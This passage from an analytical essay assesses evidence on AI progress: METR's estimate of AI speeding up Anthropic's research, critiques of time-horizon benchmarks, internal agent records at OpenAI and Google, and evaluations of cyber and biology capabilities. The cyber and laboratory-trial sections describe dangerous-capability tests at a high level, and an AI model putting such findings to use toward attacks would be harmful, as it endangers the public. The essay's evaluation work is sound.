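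That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it means readers must trust METR's judgement on the most important number. METR is easier to trust because it takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and because it published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

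Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. She reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market launch that it has crossed that threshold.

### How solid the doubling is

Rodriguez summarises the best objection to the test scores, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and a larger run tends to bring a one-off jump. If an index usually gains 14 points a year and one big run adds another 7, that year's gain is 21 points, or 1.5 times the usual rate, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed. After allowing for the jump, Ord estimates a speedup of about 1.4 times.

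Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of METR's case that Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may well be right, but outsiders can't assess the unpublished evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the claim on public data, which outsiders can check. He expected to cast doubt on the claim but ended up convinced.

Anthropic's speedup also looks smaller when compared with its competitors' models than with its own past models. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. The industry-wide index also gives some reason for caution. Since GPT-5, the top ECI score has risen at close to the rate Epoch estimated for the period after April 2024. If AI research had become twice as fast everywhere, the top score should eventually rise faster, but it may not have done so yet because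 public scores leave out the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate.

A speedup between 1.4 and 2 looks most likely on the public evidence, which covers one company and tasks that are easy to check. Even 1.4 is more than some close observers expected. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year and later said he had been seriously wrong.

### When a speedup feeds itself

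Rodriguez describes what might come next if the speedup keeps growing: two years of progress could take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Those intervals add up to a finite total,

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

so the sequence would pack unlimited progress into two years. Something would obviously stop it first, but perhaps only after AI had become far more capable.

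The intervals between generations of AI shrink only if AI speeds up research by more than the amount of research needed grows. If each generation makes research *a* times as fast, but the next needs *b* times as much research because the easy ideas are gone, development time changes by a factor of b/a with each generation. If a is 2 and b is 1, it halves every time, as in Rodriguez's example. If a is 1.5 and b is 2, each generation takes a third longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI is helping more than before.

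METR's estimate is mostly about how fast research is going now, and a year of data is too little to estimate how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find. METR's investigators saw no strongly diminishing returns, so they think further acceleration is a significant risk. But they were also told that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research and development that Claude can mostly complete from a high-level instruction, under human oversight. That share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. This growth has to slow as the share nears 100%, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first. Those tasks could also limit how fast the rest of the work proceeds.

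### Compute, power, data and money

Companies kept increasing inputs such as compute, which explains much of the growth so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites research by Whitfill and colleagues which found that compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons grew at about the same rate. If rising inputs produced the trend, it should slow when growth in those inputs slows.

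The post's author expects some slowing in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, at first used a tiny share of the compute budget. A method that uses 1% of the budget can grow a hundredfold by taking over the rest. Once it uses half, it can only double that way, and further growth has to come from a larger budget. The author also acknowledges that AI could speed up research enough to offset the slowdown.

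A hypothetical example shows how quickly larger budgets run into physical limits. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and draws 100 megawatts, and the money and power needed for each operation both fall by 30% a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, cost and power still grow 2.8-fold a year. After five years, the run costs about $172 billion and draws about 17 gigawatts, roughly the output of 17 large nuclear reactors. Spreading the work over several sites or a longer period would ease the power problem but wouldn't lower the cost.

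Revenue could pay for some of this. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company grew any faster. Tenfold growth can't last long, because a company with revenue of $50 billion would overtake the present output of the world economy in the fourth year of such growth.

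The future supply of training data is harder to assess. Researchers have so far kept finding new ways to generate data when old sources ran short, but Alexander admits that nobody knows how long they can continue. One source is tasks that can be checked automatically, as many in programming can, so data is a smaller obstacle there than in work where success takes months to judge.

METR looked for bottlenecks in compute, data and algorithms at Anthropic and found none that would prevent further progress within 12 months. Its view changed several times as it learned more, and it says it isn't confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding as well.

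Growth will quite likely slow after that year, but the effect depends on how sharply it slows. The table assumes that time horizons keep growing at the same rate as compute, starting from 12 hours in February 2026.

| Yearly growth in compute | Horizon doubles every | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6 months | early 2028 |
| 2-fold | 12 months | late 2029 |
| 1.5-fold | about 21 months | mid-2032 |

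On these numbers, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by about two years. The one-for-one link behind this estimate is crude, because methods also improved as compute grew. It probably exaggerates the effect of a slowdown if researchers can keep improving methods with the compute they already have, and understates it if they need ever more compute to test new ideas.

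## Whether benchmark trends describe real work

A time horizon that keeps doubling matters for risk only if AI is also getting better at work that nobody designed as a test. METR raised this doubt when it introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted that AI agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between rising capabilities and real-world impact was unclear. Critics have since gone much further, objecting to both the level of the time horizon and its growth rate. A large error in the growth rate does more damage to a forecast than a large error in the level.

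### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Davis praise METR's tasks, which include writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, a job that takes experts almost 24 hours. But they call it arbitrary to rank tasks by how long they take people. The time a person takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. They think someone could put together one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that takes people 30 seconds on average, and another that takes 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 could get half of each set right. METR's figure of four minutes for GPT-4 would then mostly reflect which tasks METR chose. Marcus and Davis also ask where songwriting belongs on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent half a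 decade, on and off, on "Hallelujah".

This objection is a good reason not to read the chart as a list of what AI can do, but it is weaker against the trend. The time a task takes humans predicted models' success very well on METR's own tasks, so it can't be arbitrary there. Another set of tasks would change the numbers for both GPT-4 and later models, but it would change the growth rate only if it widened or narrowed the gap between old models and new ones.

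That could easily happen outside software, the only field METR's chart covered at the time. Marcus and Davis suspect that developers have produced a lot of extra training data for software problems, which would make progress there faster than elsewhere. They say that METR's technical paper handles this carefully, but that social media posts about it, including METR's own, left out the qualifications.

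### Who set the human times

In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin considers the people METR timed far too small and biased a sample to represent software engineers in general. METR had 286 successful human attempts at the 97 tasks that supply most of the chart's data between one minute and several hours, or about three per task. It recruited the testers mainly through its employees' professional networks.

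He also objects that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work. But METR also paid bonuses that mostly rewarded speed. Each tester who succeeded at a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the task's average time, and the fastest got a further bonus at the full rate. Working slowly therefore made sense only for a tester with no hope of being fastest. On a task that averages four hours, the fastest tester earns nine hours' pay for finishing in three hours, while someone who succeeds after six hours earns eight.

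If the recorded times are twice as long as the true times for every task, each model's horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time lengthens only if the error grows with the length of the task. For example, if the true time in minutes were the recorded time raised to the power 0.8, a one-minute task would be recorded correctly, but a task recorded as 16 hours would really take about four. Even with that fourfold error, a doubling time of four months would lengthen only to five.

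A reanalysis of METR's data supports this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between testers would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would lengthen them by 28% to 47%.

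METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If so, those tasks would have taken a typical tester longer than the recorded times, and growth measured in a typical tester's hours would be faster than the chart shows. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the chart's creators has replied to the methodological criticism and thinks the central findings withstand it.

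### Tidy tasks and the 50% bar

METR lists several ways in which its original tasks were easier than real work. A program could score all of them, which rules out most questions of taste and judgement. The agent didn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks limited its resources or punished a single mistake, and the environment usually changed only through the agent's actions. METR scored the tasks for "messiness" on 16 such features. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks the study should have made this its headline result.

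It would have been a more sobering headline, but it measures the level of performance of early-2025 models, not how fast AI is improving on messy tasks. The contamination Witkin describes could affect the measured rate of improvement. About a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on have published solutions, which models may have seen in training. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions than older ones, part of the measured growth comes from memorisation.

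In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at roughly 16 hours. Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance", and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR's average curve suggests, as a rough estimate, that a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about half an hour at 95% and less than five minutes at 99%.

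A 200-fold drop is under eight doublings, which would take only a little over two years at one doubling every 3.6 months. This assumes that time horizons at the highest reliability levels grow as fast as the rest, as the 80% horizon has over the whole series. Individual models can depart from this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

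Single results at the top of the chart deserve little weight. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was very wide, and Lee reports that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### No natural unit of capability

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, which would apply even to a perfect test. Lewis argues that nobody has a scale for AI on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. People need such a scale to call AI progress exponential or to call a new model a big leap. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better.

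The table describes six invented models, each with twice the horizon of the one before. The last column uses METR's average curve.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Doublings since model A | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 0 | 23% |
| B | 2 hours | 1 | 35% |
| C | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| D | 8 hours | 3 | 65% |
| E | 16 hours | 4 | 77% |
| F | 32 hours | 5 | 86% |

If these models came out at regular intervals, charts of their performance would have different shapes depending on the measure. The horizon would grow exponentially, the number of doublings would rise in a straight line, and the success rate on four-hour tasks would follow an S-curve that has begun to flatten.

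Of the two best-known measures of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024, at about 14 points a year, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year corresponds to about 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase. People may therefore describe the same models' progress as steady or explosive depending on which measure they use.

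Forecasting is still possible. An hour of skilled work is a real quantity, even if going from one hour to two isn't the same improvement as going from 16 to 32. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to carry out a particular kind of attack needs a measure that tracks that ability and an estimate of the level that would be enough, but doesn't need a unit of general capability. Lewis's argument does mean, however, that the shape of a curve is not a reason for fear or comfort. Lewis points out that for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and improving it further would matter much less.

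### METR's harder tests

METR answered some of the criticism on 20 November 2026 with the update by Kinniment and colleagues. The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential growth continued. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

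Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive, so figures for how long the longest tasks take humans have to depend more on estimates.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are *judgement tasks*, where success is ill-defined, slow to show or open to dispute among experts. Developers can't easily train models for them with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check answers immediately.

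Models have still improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run. The ratings also illustrate Lewis's problem, because they show that models got better, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

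METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is also based on easily checked tasks, and Infobae reports that METR warned the estimate may overstate the real improvement.

METR also measures the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. This measure doesn't use human time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public project whose volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

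METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the project and up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

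This measure has a meaningful unit, and it counts the cost of computing and of failed attempts, which a pass mark leaves out. But it depends on a very uncertain estimate of what human labor costs, and METR has tried it on only one project. That project also has a score anyone can check, so even the $3,300 figure comes from the kind of work that suits AI best.

### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

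The most direct way to check whether benchmarks describe real work is to record how AI performs on the tasks employees give it. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish such records for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update of a September report, estimates how often coding agents complete tasks on their own. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

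The kind of work affected the agents' success more than its length did. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. Moving from two-to-four-hour tasks to tasks twice as long lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points. Marcus and Davis were right that measuring tasks by how long they take humans leaves out a great deal.

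The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much stronger conclusion from these records in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026). He puts the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He compares these with estimates from the ECI, converted into hours by the rule of five points per doubling, which are about six hours for Google (41 times longer) and almost nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer).

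Naam raised the figure to 16 minutes from the lower one that OpenAI's records give directly, because some researchers' requests are ambiguous or impossible and the agent's tools sometimes fail. As a rough check, a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two published success rates for October gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes before any adjustment, assuming that tasks in each band take about as long as the middle of the band. The close match is partly luck, because the curve has to extend to tasks far shorter than the two-hour ones to reach 80%, but it suggests that Naam's estimate is the right order of magnitude.

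The size of the adjustment matters a lot at this success rate. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the others completes 72% overall. The same October curve reaches 72% at 32 minutes, twice as long as at 80%. This correction would remove one of the roughly five doublings in the gap, so Naam's broad conclusion about the level would still hold.

A better explanation for much of the gap is that the two sets of hours are based on different kinds of workers. METR times capable professionals who are new to the problem. An employee who knows the code well can be much faster, up to ten times faster by one estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an employee, 16 minutes of OpenAI work could correspond to well over two hours on METR's scale, which would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam accepts that METR and the AI 2027 team knew about this difference,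 but replies that the gaps are now much larger than tenfold.

An 80% bar may also be too strict for judging how useful agents are. According to the iXBT report, OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day. The median employee said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These employees work for a company that sells agents, but their answers make sense if checking an agent's work is often much quicker than doing it. They also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people.

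### Whether the gap is growing

A gap in the level, however large, can't refute a forecast of exponential growth. It only delays it. If real work improves at the benchmark's rate, a gap of G takes

delay = doubling time × log₂ G

to make up. For a 33-fold gap, log₂ G is about five, so at 3.6 months per doubling the delay is about 18 months. AI would then do in real work in the spring of 2028 what the benchmark estimates credit it with in the autumn of 2026. For Google's 41-fold gap, the delay is about 19 months. Anyone who was worried about the benchmark trend would have only a modest reason to relax.

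If AI performance improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the gap between them widens every month. The table starts from OpenAI's 33-fold gap, on the assumption that the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Real-work horizon doubles every | Time to reach today's benchmark estimate | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 33-fold |
| 5 months | about 2 years | 63-fold |
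| 7 months | about 3 years | 101-fold |
| 19 months | about 8 years | 215-fold |

The growth rate for real work therefore matters much more than the 33-fold gap. Naam says the evidence favours the rows with slower growth. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. Google published data for only one time period, so its data can't show a growth rate.

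OpenAI's own figures for March and October are more mixed. In October, agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they completed only 23% of tasks half as long. So, without any adjustment or fitted curve, the length of task they could handle at success rates in this range more than doubled in seven months. Fitting curves to the published rates gives the following estimates.

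| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% row is fairly close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% row matches Naam's finding of slow growth. The 80% row is much less certain, since it depends on extending both curves down to tasks far shorter than any in the published rates. But the rows plausibly differ because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, as they would if a fixed share of requests failed for reasons unrelated to length. If 15% of requests were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 85%, and the 80% horizon would rise slowly however good the agents became. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, so his finding depends on the adjustment being right in every month he compares.

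OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. Researchers who trust an agent more will probably give it vaguer and harder requests, which would hide some of its progress. If people learn which tasks agents are good at and stop giving them the rest, the results could instead exaggerate progress. METR's benchmark avoids both problems because every model attempts the same tasks, though these are tidier than the ones employees care about.

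So far, the records support Naam's claim about the level of real-work performance but don't settle how fast it is growing. Real-work performance at 80% success is far below the benchmark estimates and seems to have fallen further behind, while performance on longer tasks at lower success rates has roughly kept up. The whole series covers less than a year, and Naam's slow period lasts four months, barely longer than one doubling on METR's chart. If real-work performance were doubling every seven months, the gap would have widened by only about 45% in those four months, which is less than the effect of assuming that one request in ten is impossible. Another year of records on a fixed sample of employees' tasks would be far more informative, because by then the gap would be about 33-fold if real-work performance had kept pace with the benchmarks and 100-fold if it had doubled every seven months.

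## What each approach predicted about dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's and Google's internal records average over many kinds of work, as do most benchmark trends. A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons, and is usually much narrower. Even a perfectly smooth general trend can be a poor guide to when a particular danger will arrive. One reason is that dangerous projects tend to have many steps, and even small error rates compound across them.

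### Steady gains and sudden success

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, an agent has the same chance p of getting each one right, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is p³². The table compares this attack with a shorter and a longer one.

| Success at each step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
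| 90% | 43% | 3% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 28% |

On the 8-step attack, the agent seems to improve gradually. On the 32-step attack, ten attempts would probably produce no successes if the agent's success rate at each step were 90%, about two at 95% and about seven at 99%. Anyone who counted only finished attacks would think the agent had suddenly learned to hack, although its success rate at each step had risen by just nine percentage points. The 128-step attack would still look impossible at 95%.

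Small improvements in recovering from errors matter for the same reason. If an agent with a 90% success rate at each step starts noticing and repairing half its mistakes, its success rate rises to 95%, and it becomes nearly six times as likely to finish the task.

To predict the jump, a forecaster would need a good curve for p, the number of steps in the attack, and the reliability an attacker needs from the agent. Forecasters usually don't know the last two. If the failure rate at each step halves every six months, the success rate per step takes about 14 months to rise from 95% to 99%, so two forecasters who agree on the curve can disagree by more than a year about when the agent becomes dangerous.

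Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 about sudden jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, including arithmetic on short numbers, where smaller models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that was right, a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

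Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring rules had produced most of the apparent jumps in ability. An exact-match rule, for example, marks a sum wrong if one digit is wrong. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

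This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them harmless. An intrusion that fails at step 31 may gain the attacker very little, so the all-or-nothing score could be the one that matters for risk. Measuring progress through the steps, as well as counting completed attacks, can still give some warning.

Later work gives both approaches some support. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against models' prediction error instead of their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) predicted some jumps in scores by giving smaller models extra training on the task. Their method worked only for models trained with up to about four times as much compute, which at recent growth rates gives at most a year's warning.

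### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, calculates a time horizon at an 80% success rate for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

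AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025 and which had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon doubled every eight months from then, it would reach about half an hour by mid-May 2026, or about 48 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. A forecaster using either trend would have correctly predicted that the horizon would grow but greatly underestimated the growth.

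Six tasks is a small sample, and the times humans need for them are mostly estimates. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The earlier trend is more robust, since the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI doesn't yet know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 represent a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

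AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in six of ten attempts.

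Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, half of the attack, which a count of finished attacks alone would miss. In the independent-step model, three successes in ten imply about 96% reliability at each step, and six in ten imply about 98%. Ten attempts are too few to measure such a difference well, and the real steps aren't equally hard. If they were, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one run in five. Opus 4.6 never finished, so a few difficult steps may have been stopping it.

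### The view from early 2025

In early 2025, someone who judged AI risk by current systems had good reason to be calm about autonomous attacks. According to AISI, no model before April 2025 could complete any of its expert-level hacking challenges, which test one skill at a time. An observer could reasonably expect AI to help unskilled attackers with simple jobs but not to take over a network by itself. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges.

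Someone forecasting from trends in March 2025 could have used METR's seven-month doubling time, which implies 3.6-fold growth over the next 13 months. The best cyber horizon that March was about six minutes, estimated by working back from Sonnet 4.5 at AISI's later rate, so the forecaster would have expected roughly 20 minutes by April 2026. On METR's average curve, that corresponds to less than two hours at 50% success. Even allowing for the much larger token budget in the simulated network, this is far short of an attack that takes a person 20 hours.

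Neither method would have predicted the actual result. The trend was the better guide because it at least indicated that the reassuring assessment of current systems would soon be out of date.

A forecaster who started from the difficulty of the tasks might have best predicted the order in which dangerous capabilities would arrive. Software tests can take seconds, while growing a virus takes manual work, equipment and days of waiting, and if it fails, the cause is unclear. This reasoning suggests that dangerous cyber capabilities would arrive well before biological ones, but it doesn't give a date for either, and it is much more persuasive in hindsight.

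OpenAI's classifications of its own models also changed quickly. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as the first to reach "Critical". In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, "High" meant roughly that a model removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical" meant roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. "Critical" is a much higher threshold, but the two announcements were only seven months apart. That interval is a poor measure of how fast the capability grew, because the first classification was precautionary and OpenAI was judging its own products.

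Critics can still say that these capabilities have caused little harm. Epoch AI describes sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The lack of a catastrophe is useful evidence about the later steps between capability and catastrophe, but weak evidence about the capability itself, and a few months without a disaster can't rule out a rare one. AISI concedes part of the sceptics' case, because its simulated networks had no active defenders, the models already had access to them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

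### Novices in a laboratory

In biology the question is usually one of *uplift*, meaning how much better a person performs with AI help than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A model's high test score doesn't imply that it greatly increases people's ability to cause harm, because they may already be able to find the same information online, or may be unable to use what the model tells them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the available research, described that research in its abstract as early-stage and often speculative.

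The best evidence so far comes from a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off. Staff assessed the samples without knowing who had used AI.

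Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

The interval is this wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the results make an average uplift of fivefold seem very unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold as an example of the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, which they suggest such studies should be designed to detect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance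 novices in molecular biology?* likewise claims some confidence that there was no large effect.

There were signs of a smaller benefit from AI. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This looks a little like Opus 4.6's result on the simulated network, in that both showed more progress through the steps but no more finished attempts. The laboratory differences were small, though, and could be due to chance.

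### Why both sides cite the trial

People who judge by current systems can point out that the models in the trial already did very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why virus experiments go wrong. Experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and the latest models score between 55% and 61%. Novices using AI scored 28%, which is higher than the experts but well below what a model can score alone.

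The gap between digital and physical work is even wider. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biological tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Older studies with GPT-4-era models had found little or no uplift in planning an attack. The studies used different tasks, so their results don't establish a steep trend, and none of the tasks involved handling a sample.

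The trial shows some of what written tests leave out. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, those who had AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Someone who judges by the trend will say that the trial covers only the models of 2025. Its participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last weeks. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from leading models.

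A reanalysis by SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test, and the think tank RAND supports this objection. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from laboratory notebooks that only 29 of the people with AI had used both the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method in their last attempt at one of the core tasks. Clumsy laboratory work had looked like the main obstacle because, in the original data, 56 seemed to have chosen the right pieces but only 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). They trace much of the trouble to wrong advice from the models and report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

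If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed that task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. They would still have had two other core tasks to complete. Better advice could therefore help a good deal, but the laboratory work would still be a barrier.

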